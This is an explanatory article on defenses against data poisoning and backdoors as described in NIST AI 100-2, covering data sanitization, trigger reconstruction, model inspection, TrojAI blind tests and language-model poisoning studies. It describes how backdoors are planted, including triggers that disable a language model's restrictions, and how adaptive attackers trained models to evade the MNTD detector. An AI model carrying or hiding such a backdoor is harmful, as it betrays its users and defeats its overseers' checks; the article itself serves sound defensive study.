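# Defenses against poisoned data and backdoors in NIST AI 100-2: data sanitization, trigger reconstruction and model inspection

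## What NIST AI 100-2 says about defending against poisoned data and backdoors

NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The attacks it covers include data poisoning and backdoors. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training samples so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, a word or another feature the attacker chooses. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model directly.

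### How poisoning and backdoors work

The standard example is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a single target class. When the owner trains the model in the ordinary way, it learns to connect the patch with the target class, and afterwards it assigns any image with the patch to that class. For example, if the model sorts road signs and the target class is a speed limit, it classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign only when the patch is present. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input when the model is in use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature needs both.

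The taxonomy separates backdoor poisoning from two other kinds of data poisoning by the damage each does. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse, and the attacker's ideal result is a model nobody can use. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter this way by adding spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail to its training data. The filter then rejected more legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen samples and needs no trigger. An attacker who controls the labels can do this by adding several samples with the wrong label. Backdoor poisoning affects any input that carries the trigger.

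Availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy tests, but a backdoored model can pass them because the test set doesn't contain the trigger.

Attackers do not always control the labels. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method determine its label. Poisoning without control of the labels is called clean-label poisoning. It typically takes more samples but is a more realistic threat. Triggers are also no longer limited to a fixed patch. Researchers have made triggers that change position from image to image, spread across the whole image, or consist of physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings. Some backdoors survive when a later user fine-tunes (further trains) the model's last layers on clean data.

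### Who wrote the document, and its standing

Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST released a first draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* for public comment in March 2023 (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, then at Robust Intelligence, joined them for the final version (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which NIST labels E2023 although it came out in January 2024. The March 2025 edition, E2025, added two authors, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST.

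NIST describes the guidelines in AI 100-2 as voluntary, and the text states that they have no legal force. NIST AI 100-2 draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research. The authors did not test products, and section 2.3.3, on backdoors, gives no detection rates. When NIST AI 100-2 calls a defense effective, it relies on the papers it cites. The literature review is not exhaustive. By July 2024, the authors had counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021.

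The March 2025 edition, E2025, is the current text for now, but a new draft came out on November 9, 2026, and is open for comment until December 18. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and Davies, 2026) builds on the AI 100-2 series under a new number, SP 2400-102. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", meaning systems that act through tools as well as answering questions. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence" and replaces the "AI" of earlier editions.

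### What the defender must hold

E2025 describes four classes of defense against backdoors: training data sanitization, trigger reconstruction, model inspection and sanitization, and certified defenses. In practice, the choice among them depends on whether the defender has the training data or only a finished model.

A developer who collects data and trains a model can use training data sanitization, which finds and removes poisoned samples before the model is trained for use. It relies on poisoned samples differing from ordinary ones. Some methods search for outliers in the latent feature space, the network's internal numerical representation of the samples. Activation Clustering groups samples by this representation, in the hope that the poisoned ones form their own group. Because the representation comes from a trained network, the developer in practice trains once, cleans the data, and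 trains again. The developer could instead use a certified defense, a training method with a proof that poisoning up to a stated number of samples cannot change a prediction.

A company that downloads or buys a model may not get the training data from the supplier. It can instead use trigger reconstruction, which searches the trained model for the input pattern that activates a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, the earliest such method, looks for the pattern that most reliably makes the model misclassify test samples. Model inspection means examining a trained model before deployment to judge whether it contains a backdoor. One inspection method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), trains a second model, a meta-classifier, to tell backdoored models from clean ones. If inspection finds a backdoor, the defender can attempt model sanitization, which removes the backdoor by pruning (cutting out parts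 of the network), retraining or fine-tuning.

Several of these defenses need data as well as the finished model, so a buyer who has only the model file has fewer options than the list suggests. Neural Cleanse needs ordinary inputs to test its patterns on, MNTD needs data to build its example models, and retraining also requires data.

Once someone notices a successful attack on a deployed model, another technique, poison forensics, traces it back to the malicious training samples. Only organizations that have kept their training data can use it.

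### Where the classes overlap

The classes overlap. Vassilev and colleagues list a method by Khaddaj and colleagues under trigger reconstruction, but later in the same section they describe it as a way to identify and remove the training samples that correspond to the backdoor, which is data sanitization. They list DeepInspect under model inspection, although it uses a generative model to learn what the possible triggers look like, which is trigger reconstruction, and then patches the network to remove the backdoor. Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data and trains on the parts separately, appears both as a certified defense against backdoors and as "robust training" against availability poisoning. The word "sanitization" also covers two different operations, cleaning a dataset and repairing a model.

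Some overlap between classes is acceptable in a taxonomy, but it makes the class names a poor guide to what each method needs, so readers have to check each method separately. For example, the trigger reconstruction entry includes a method that requires the original training data, which someone with only a downloaded model doesn't have.

### The limits that the document admits

Most of the defenses come from research on image classifiers based on convolutional neural networks and on backdoors with fixed trigger patterns, and they may not work in other settings. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Severi and colleagues on malware classifiers, where two sanitization methods, Activation Clustering and spectral signatures, failed against clean-label backdoors. Trigger reconstruction and model inspection also have difficulty with triggers that depend on meaning or change with the input, because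 there is no single fixed pattern to find.

Data sanitization works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the training data than against small, stealthy attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for the attacker, since using fewer or subtler poisoned samples makes an attack harder to detect but also less likely to succeed. How much this trade-off helps defenders depends on how many poisoned samples an attack needs.

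The main objection to meta-classifiers is the amount of computation they require. A defender has to train thousands of shadow models, some clean and some backdoored, as examples for the detector to learn from before it can classify a single suspect model. This may be tolerable for a small image classifier, but it seems impractical for a large language model.

The field also lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from papers with different assumptions and methods are "routinely incomparable". Vassilev and colleagues add that researchers who propose a defense should also try to break it. This takes time, which makes evaluations weaker, and new defenses often look very powerful but then fail quickly against attacks their developers had not foreseen. That is a good reason to be careful with any figure that comes only from a defense's own developers.

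The most serious gap that NIST AI 100-2 acknowledges is in the supply chain. An attacker who supplies the model or its training code does not need to touch the data. For example, many training programs use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step. In Dropout Attack, the attacker manipulates these random choices, which can lower the model's accuracy on selected classes. Formally verifying the training program, as cryptographers do with their protocols, might help in principle, but the randomness in machine learning makes this harder. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem", and they point to TrojAI, a US government research program on Trojan detection that includes NIST.

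### What changed between the two editions

The 2024 edition has three classes of backdoor defense. The 2025 edition adds certified defenses to the section on backdoors and names four: BagFlip, Deep Partition Aggregation, Deep Finite Aggregation and FCert. Vassilev and colleagues had already discussed certified defenses in the closing chapter of the 2024 edition. As protection against availability poisoning, they had also listed voting among several models and training with added noise to certify a model against flipped labels.

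E2025 also adds architectural backdoors, in which the attacker maliciously changes the network's structure. The attacker needs access to the model's design or training environment, so the danger is greatest for a customer who outsources training, for example to a cloud service. Cleaning the dataset does not remove the backdoor, because it is not in the data.

Both editions mention differential privacy as a defense against targeted poisoning, but E2025 omits a useful warning about its limits. Differential privacy is a property of a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the result. In its basic form, with a privacy parameter ε, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. This limits the influence of one poisoned sample, but for k samples the bound grows to e^(kε). If ε is 1, the bound is about 2.7 for one sample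 and about 22,000 for ten, which rules out almost nothing. The 2024 edition warns that the protection "starts to fade" once an attack needs multiple samples. E2025 keeps only the caution that differentially private models may be less accurate. The mathematical limit still applies, so the omission could mislead a reader who has only the newer text.

The general recommendation is also weaker in the 2025 edition. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that data and model sanitization techniques "should be widely used", in combination with cryptographic proof of where data came from. The 2025 edition says instead that these techniques reduce the impact of a range of attacks and can be combined with such proof. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how well defenses will hold up as attacks grow more sophisticated. The 2025 wording seems to fit the evidence better, given the limits described above.

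### Advice for generative AI

The 2024 edition covered the poisoning of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, only briefly. Vassilev and colleagues reported that researchers had caused targeted failures by poisoning just 0.001% of an uncurated, web-scale training set. Many such datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and change what people later download from it. The advice was mostly ordinary software security. It advised developers to scan model files for vulnerabilities and store them in a safe format such as safetensors, because several common formats allow a file to run arbitrary code when someone opens it. However, a scanner that catches code hidden in a file may well miss a backdoor in the model's learned behavior.

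In E2025, Vassilev and colleagues cover poisoning at greater length and also describe attacks on later stages of training, including instruction tuning, where a model learns to follow requests, and training on human feedback. A trigger word planted at one of these stages could disable a model's restrictions on any subject. A poisoned coding assistant could suggest insecure code. Customers who build on someone else's model face an added risk because backdoors can persist through both the customers' own fine-tuning and further safety training.

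Much of the advice in Section 3.2.3 overlaps with that for predictive models. The most concrete measure is to verify downloads. The provider of a dataset publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, and whoever downloads the data computes the hash again and compares the two. This detects content changed through a hijacked domain, but not poison that was already there when the provider computed the hash. The 2024 edition also warned that the method may not scale well to some large distributed datasets. Developers can also filter the data for poisoned samples, although Vassilev and colleagues concede that finding them in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

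For the model itself, NIST AI 100-2 mentions two approaches, both more proposals than established practice. One is to look for backdoor features with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output. The other is to watch for triggers while the model is in use and counteract them when they appear. Finally, it advises designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and build the surrounding application so that an output controlled by an attacker can do little harm. This is the only measure in the section that still works if the backdoor goes unnoticed, and it is probably the soundest for an organization that has bought its model from someone else.

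Some chatbots look up documents in a reference database before they answer, and an attacker who adds a poisoned document to that database can steer the answers. E2025 classes this as indirect prompt injection rather than training-data poisoning, because the model reads the document when it answers and does not learn from it in training.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

E2025 adds a section describing three real incidents. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and users poisoned it so badly in less than 24 hours that the company took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious messages would get through. In the third incident, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files,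 and caused it to misclassify that family.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. This is in some tension with their remark that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models. The three incidents suggest that poisoning is least difficult against systems that keep learning from new data after release. All three involved such systems, and in each case the attackers made their poisoned samples once the system was public. None of the incidents, as E2025 describes them, involved a trigger. E2025 places model inspection before deployment, but an inspection then would have found nothing wrong in these three cases because the poison had not yet arrived.

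## How the defenses work and how they did in their developers' experiments

The researchers who proposed each class of defense provided the first evidence for it. Their experiments date from 2008 to 2019, and most used image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards.

### Training data sanitization

RONI, one of the oldest sanitization methods, drops a training sample if adding it makes the model less accurate. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues introduced it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) as "Reject On Negative Impact", which describes the method better than Vassilev and colleagues' expansion, "Region of Non-Interest". To test an email, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 other emails for training and 50 for validation. They trained the spam filter with and without the tested email and compared the number of mistakes on the validation emails. They did this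 five times with different draws and averaged the results.

Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on the attack that fills spam with long runs of ordinary words. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those two numbers caught every attack email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam emails. They called the experiment preliminary, and the attack was easy to spot, since some of the emails contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. RONI failed when the attacker wanted to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid, because the harm fell mainly on that message and the validation emails did not include it.

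*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that backdoors create the same problem, because the validation data contains no triggers. Retraining a deep network to test each sample would also take far too long. Their method, Activation Clustering, examines the network's activations, the values that its internal units produce. A backdoored network may put a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker in the same class, but for different reasons, and Chen and colleagues expected the activations to show the difference.

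The developer first trains a network on the suspect data, then runs every training sample through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, the developer compresses each sample's activations to about ten numbers and splits the samples into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them contains the poisoned samples.

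Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide:

- **Retraining without the cluster.** The developer trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. If most of them get their own label, they are probably legitimate. If most go to a single other class, they are probably poisoned, and that class is where they came from. The score is the number in the first group divided by the number in the second, with a threshold of 1. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54.
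- **Comparing cluster sizes.** This is faster because it needs no retraining. With 15% of a class poisoned, one cluster usually held 15% of the samples, while clean classes split more evenly. It breaks down when there is a lot of poison. A class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71, and two clean classes of digits split 30/70.
- **Measuring how well two clusters fit.** This was the least reliable of the three. The warning signs got the same score, 0.09, with and without poison.

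The clustering itself worked almost perfectly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class, and the method sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly, while clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class barely affected the result. The method made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned, or on film reviews, where the poisoned samples were positive reviews labeled as negative, with the signature "-travelerthehorse" added at the end as the trigger.

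However, the attacker in these tests always poisoned at least 10% of the class. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not get a backdoor to work at 10% or below. But in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of program code succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned. It is therefore unclear from the 2018 results whether the clusters would separate as well in a small attack, where sanitization is likely to struggle according to E2025.

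In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) scored each sample by how far the model's internal representation of it lay along the direction in which representations of its class vary most. They then removed the highest-scoring samples and retrained the model. In most of their tests on small photographs, the backdoor then succeeded about as often as it did on a clean model.

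### Trigger reconstruction

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean model classify every image as a stop sign normally requires changing a large part of each image, but in a backdoored model a small sticker is enough. A class that takes an unusually small change to reach is therefore suspicious.

The defender needs full access to the model, some correctly labeled clean images and a graphics processor. For each class, an optimizer searches for a pattern Δ, which gives every pixel a color, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask controls how much of the pattern shows. Adding the pattern to an image x gives

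x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

so a pixel with a mask value of 0 stays as it was, and a pixel with a value of 1 takes the pattern's color. The optimizer looks for the m and Δ that minimize

loss(f(x′), target class) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The loss is low when the model f puts the altered images in the target class. |m| is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers, and λ sets how much size counts. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still ended up in the target class.

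This produces one possible trigger per class, and the defender then checks whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose a model has ten classes and the masks have sizes 12, 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54. The median is 49.5, and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that value, is 2.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this deviation by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The class at 12 is 37.5 below the median, so it scores 37.5/(1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 10.1, and the defender flags it because the threshold is 2. The class at 46 scores only 0.9. In this example, a backdoor would escape detection if its smallest working mask were larger than about 42.

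Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They trained four in the style of BadNets, on digits, traffic signs and two collections of faces. The trigger in these four was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and 10% to 20% of the training images were poisoned. The other two were face recognition models from an earlier attack paper, with triggers covering 7% of the image. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The result is good, but the sample is small, and a method that detects only 61% of such models would still detect all six about one time in twenty.

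In two of the backdoored models, Neural Cleanse also flagged classes that had no backdoor: 23 in a model with 1,283 classes and one in a model with 2,622. It still correctly identified both models as backdoored.

Neural Cleanse finds a pattern that activates the backdoor, but it may not be the attacker's pattern. In the four BadNets-style models, the reconstructed triggers looked similar to the originals and appeared in the right place. In the other two models, they appeared in a different part of the image and were roughly a sixth and an eleventh of the original size.

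Wang and colleagues also tested when their method fails. On traffic signs, it no longer detected the backdoor when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. It also had trouble when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small masks were then no longer unusual. The search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, so a person looking at them could have noticed the backdoors. If a trigger works only on images from certain classes, the defender has to search every pair of classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. This search worked when they tried it, but they tested only one pair of digits.

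The basic search was slow for models with many classes. It took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor for the model with 1,283 classes, although a version that stopped early on unpromising classes took 1.3 hours. Wang, Mei and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that methods of this kind also miss triggers that are not fixed patterns, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

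*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) stimulates each neuron and looks for any that push the output toward one class whatever the input. It then reconstructs a trigger from those neurons. With a single clean image per class, its detection rate was above 90% in most tests.

### Removing the backdoor

A reconstructed trigger can help the defender remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of removing it, the first of which was pruning. They compared how strongly each neuron in the second-to-last layer responded to images with and without the reconstructed trigger, and switched off the neurons with the largest difference. On traffic signs, switching off 30% of the neurons cut the attack success rate from 97% to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. On one of the face models, accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning an earlier layer worked better, cutting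 attack success to below 1% and lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points in all four BadNets-style models.

Pruning failed on one of the models from the earlier attack paper. With 30% of the neurons turned off, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A real defender, who could test only with the reconstructed trigger, would probably conclude that the backdoor was mostly gone.

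The second method, unlearning, was more reliable. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to some training images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one more pass. The table compares the results, in percentages, with those of one more pass on clean images alone.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after unlearning | Attack success before | Attack success after unlearning | Attack success after clean images only |
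|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.54 | 97.69 | 99.90 | 0.57 | 93.37 |
| Traffic signs | 96.51 | 92.91 | 97.40 | 0.14 | 95.69 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.50 | 97.90 | 97.20 | 6.70 | 95.10 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 95.69 | 97.38 | 97.03 | 6.09 | 93.30 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 70.80 | 79.20 | 99.90 | 3.70 | 10.91 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 71.40 | 78.80 | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Unlearning reduced attack success to 6.7% or less in every model and lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. Training on clean images alone barely affected the four BadNets-style backdoors. For unlearning, Wang and colleagues used 10% of the original training set, except for PubFig, where they used all of it. Someone who buys a model may not have that data.

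A developer who has the data can repair the model more directly. After Activation Clustering found the poisoned digits, Chen and colleagues gave them their correct labels and continued training on those samples. This took 14 passes, while training from scratch on the full dataset took 80. The error rate on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, which had been 31% to 35% depending on the class, fell to at most 1.6%.

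### Model inspection

Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor is a small shortcut into one class. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tried to avoid such an assumption. Their method, MNTD, trains a meta-classifier on examples to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The defender doesn't need access to the suspect model's internals, but does need to send it inputs, read the probabilities it returns, and have a small set of clean data for the same task.

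The defender first trains the shadow models. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models for each task. For each backdoored model, they randomly chose a trigger and its position, transparency and target class, then poisoned between 5% and 50% of the data. They ran the same ten inputs through every shadow model and combined each model's outputs into one list, which has 100 numbers for a task with ten classes. The meta-classifier, a small neural network, learned to predict from this list whether a model had a backdoor.

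The ten inputs start as random noise. Backdoored and clean models produce similar outputs for most inputs, so during training Xu and colleagues adjusted the ten inputs, together with the meta-classifier, to make the outputs differ as much as possible. To inspect a suspect model, the defender runs it on the ten inputs and gets a score from the meta-classifier.

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on about 2,300 backdoored and 1,300 clean models, far more than the six backdoored models in the Neural Cleanse paper. The tasks covered digits, small photographs, spoken commands, electricity use and film reviews. The average AUC was above 0.97, ranging from 0.89 on film reviews to 0.9999 on one of the digit tests. On the same image models, Neural Cleanse scored about 0.9 for digits but only 0.54 and 0.57 for photographs, which is little better than guessing. This was not an independent test, because Xu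 and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, but it suggests that success on six models was not enough to show that Neural Cleanse works on image classifiers in general.

In the main tests, the shadow models had the same architecture as the suspect models, and the triggers were of similar kinds. MNTD also did well on some backdoors it had not trained on, with an AUC of at least 0.89 for new trigger shapes and at least 0.98 when the trigger moved every class to the next one. The AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 when Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on cat-and-dog classifiers with an architecture left out of its training. At 0.81, the detector ranks a random clean model as more suspicious than a random backdoored one about one time in five.

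Preparing the detector for digit classifiers took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, at 12 seconds per shadow model. After that, each inspection took under 3 milliseconds. This suits a marketplace that checks many small models for the same task. Xu and colleagues also got good results with only 256 shadow models, which would reduce the computation that E2025 describes as a drawback.

Two other inspection methods look for signs of a backdoor without training shadow models. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) makes heatmaps of the parts of an image that drive each output and checks how sparse, smooth and persistent the heatmaps are. Its developers reported much better results than Neural Cleanse on digits and traffic signs. DeepInspect learns to generate likely triggers and needs no clean data. Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its developers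 had not released the code.

### Attackers who adapt

The developers chose the attacks in all of these experiments, and most were older than the defense. A harder test would use an attacker who has read the paper and designs a backdoor to evade the defense.

Chen and colleagues did not test such an attacker. They argued that Activation Clustering would be hard to evade, because the poisoned samples would have to produce the same activations as real members of the target class in a network that the attacker does not control. They saw no obvious way to do this but said that the question needed more work. Their argument covers only attackers who supply data, since someone who supplies the finished model also controls the training. Wang and colleagues went further by varying the size, number and shape of the triggers, but they did not test a model that an attacker had trained specifically to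 keep its mask sizes normal.

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD against an attacker who has a copy of the meta-classifier and its ten inputs. While training the backdoored model, the attacker adds the detector's score to the quantity that training minimizes, so the model learns to look clean while keeping its backdoor. These models evaded the standard version of MNTD every time, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. The same detector had averaged above 0.97 against attackers who did not try to evade it.

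Xu and colleagues responded by giving the meta-classifier random weights, which the defender keeps secret and can change for each inspection, and adjusting only the ten inputs. The attacker then has to practice on a different random meta-classifier and hope that the result carries over. Against this attacker the AUC averaged 0.89, a large improvement, and ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the tests. However, the attacker practiced on only one substitute. An attacker with more computing power could practice on many, which they did not test.

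## How the defenses did in independent and blind trials

### Filtering malware samples

The warning about clean-label backdoors in NIST AI 100-2 comes from an experiment on malware classifiers. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues added a trigger to 6,000 harmless Windows programs, 1% of the training set, and left the labels correct, so that the classifier would accept malware carrying the same trigger. Alina Oprea, one of the researchers, later co-wrote NIST AI 100-2.

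They then tried three filters that used only the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier. The first was an adapted version of spectral signatures. The second grouped samples into clusters, an idea borrowed from Activation Clustering, and the third was Isolation Forest, a general method for finding outliers. The table shows the results for the stealthiest of three attacks.

| Classifier | Filter | Poisoned programs removed | Harmless programs removed |
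|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Clustering | 1,607 (27%) | 115,282 (38%) |
| Decision trees | Spectral signatures | 328 (5%) | 45,000 (15%) |
| Decision trees | Isolation Forest | 204 (3%) | 8,927 (3%) |
| Neural network | Clustering | 1,610 (27%) | 120,401 (40%) |
| Neural network | Spectral signatures | 904 (15%) | 45,000 (15%) |
| Neural network | Isolation Forest | 175 (3%) | 13,289 (4%) |

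Deleting programs at random would have worked about as well as the filters, and sometimes better. However, unlike the original methods, the filters did not examine a network's activations, so this result is weaker evidence against Activation Clustering and spectral signatures than NIST AI 100-2 implies.

Against the two cruder attacks, Isolation Forest removed all 6,000 poisoned programs and at most about 5% of the harmless ones when it used only the short list of important features. With all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned programs.

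The stealthiest attack was the least effective. The backdoored decision trees still detected 83% of the malware that carried the trigger, compared with 56% to 59% under the less stealthy attacks. NIST AI 100-2 describes this trade-off between stealth and success.

### How much poison a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how much poisoned data a successful attack needs (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Xander Davies, one of the main contributors, also co-wrote E2025.

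Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every size of model with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

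So few poisoned documents are a problem for filters that compare groups of samples. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model was trained on about 155 million documents, and roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested Activation Clustering with at least 10% of a class poisoned. At one in 620,000, the poison is unlikely to form a visible cluster or to affect the direction in which the data vary most.

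A filter that judges each document separately does not have this problem, and it could probably recognize long runs of random tokens. Removing 60% of the 250 poisoned documents might have been enough to stop the attack, since 100 were too few for it to work. But an attacker who expected such a filter could submit 625 documents, still a tiny number, so that 250 would get through.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many poisoned samples the attack needed. Still, a dataset of that size is small enough to inspect closely, and the poisoned answers in this case were openly harmful.

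Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and its effect slowly weakened as training continued on clean data.

### TrojAI's blind tests

Most of the independent evidence on finished models comes from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the program's final results. The program assumed that the defender had bought or downloaded a model and could not see its training data, so it mostly excluded data sanitization.

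The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In a typical round, they published some labeled models for the teams to practice on and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a program, and NIST ran it on the secret models inside a virtual machine with no network access. The teams could not look at the secret models or adjust the detector while it ran.

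Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, so they could still fit a detector to the secret test by trial and error. In many rounds, NIST held back a second secret set to measure this overfitting. It also reduced the number of practice models over time to favor detectors that work with few examples.

The main score was eventually AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. These are some of the results for trigger reconstruction, which the program called trigger inversion:

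| Round | Task of the models | Secret test models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Image classification | 288 | SRI 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of text | 504 | Purdue 0.94, Indiana 0.95 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of text | 480 | Purdue 0.94, Indiana 0.79 |
| January 2022 | Several text tasks | 420 | Purdue 0.92, SRI 0.85, Indiana 0.75 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | Purdue 0.96 |
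| September 2022 | Image classification | 216 | SRI 0.86 |
| July 2023 | Playing a simple game | 238 | SRI 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 48 | SRI 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | Purdue 1.00, SRI 1.00 |

These scores are good for a blind test, and much better than Neural Cleanse's results on photographs in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but they were not stable. The score of Indiana University's detector fell from 0.95 to 0.79 in a month on the same kind of task. The number of practice models also dropped from 1,656 to 48, which may explain the fall, although Purdue's score did not change. Reese and colleagues also found that methods developed for images often failed on text, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

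### Looking for backdoors in the weights

The other main approach in TrojAI was weight analysis, a form of model inspection that looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters without running the model. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights in TrojAI image classifiers predicted backdoors no better than guessing, although a backdoored network might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. When they gave a detector the size of each layer's weights separately, it was right 64% of the time.

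Their own method treats every weight as a possible sign of a backdoor. If all the models started from the same public model, the defender first subtracts that model's weights, which leaves only the changes from later training. The defender then picks the 1,000 weights that best separate clean example models from backdoored ones and fits a linear classifier to them. Models trained from random starting weights are harder to compare because the same unit can end up in a different position in each network. Sorting the weights by size within each layer makes the comparison easier.

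Huster and colleagues reported that the method worked remarkably well on many of the TrojAI tasks, but they concentrated on rounds with at least 40 labeled models per architecture. Like MNTD, the method requires someone to train these example models, and a company that downloads one language model has no such collection.

Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available. Its effectiveness "degrades significantly" on large, complex networks because the changes a backdoor makes are hard to distinguish from the other weights. Trigger inversion needs more computation but became the more successful approach as the models grew.

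### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

Trigger inversion is much harder on a language model than on an image classifier. Neural Cleanse can try every class in a classifier as the attacker's target, but in a language model the target could be any text. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ different seven-token outputs.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues' *BAIT* avoids this by searching for the backdoor's output, one token at a time. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger appears. The model has learned that sentence so well that the first word alone tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts and checks what the model would write next. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. BAIT flags the model if one token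 leads to the same continuation every time, with an average probability above 0.9.

Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability, so BAIT sometimes looks one token further ahead. In one model, the hidden output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". BAIT still chose "have", because the most likely token after "We have" was "kidnapped", at 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" reached only 0.17.

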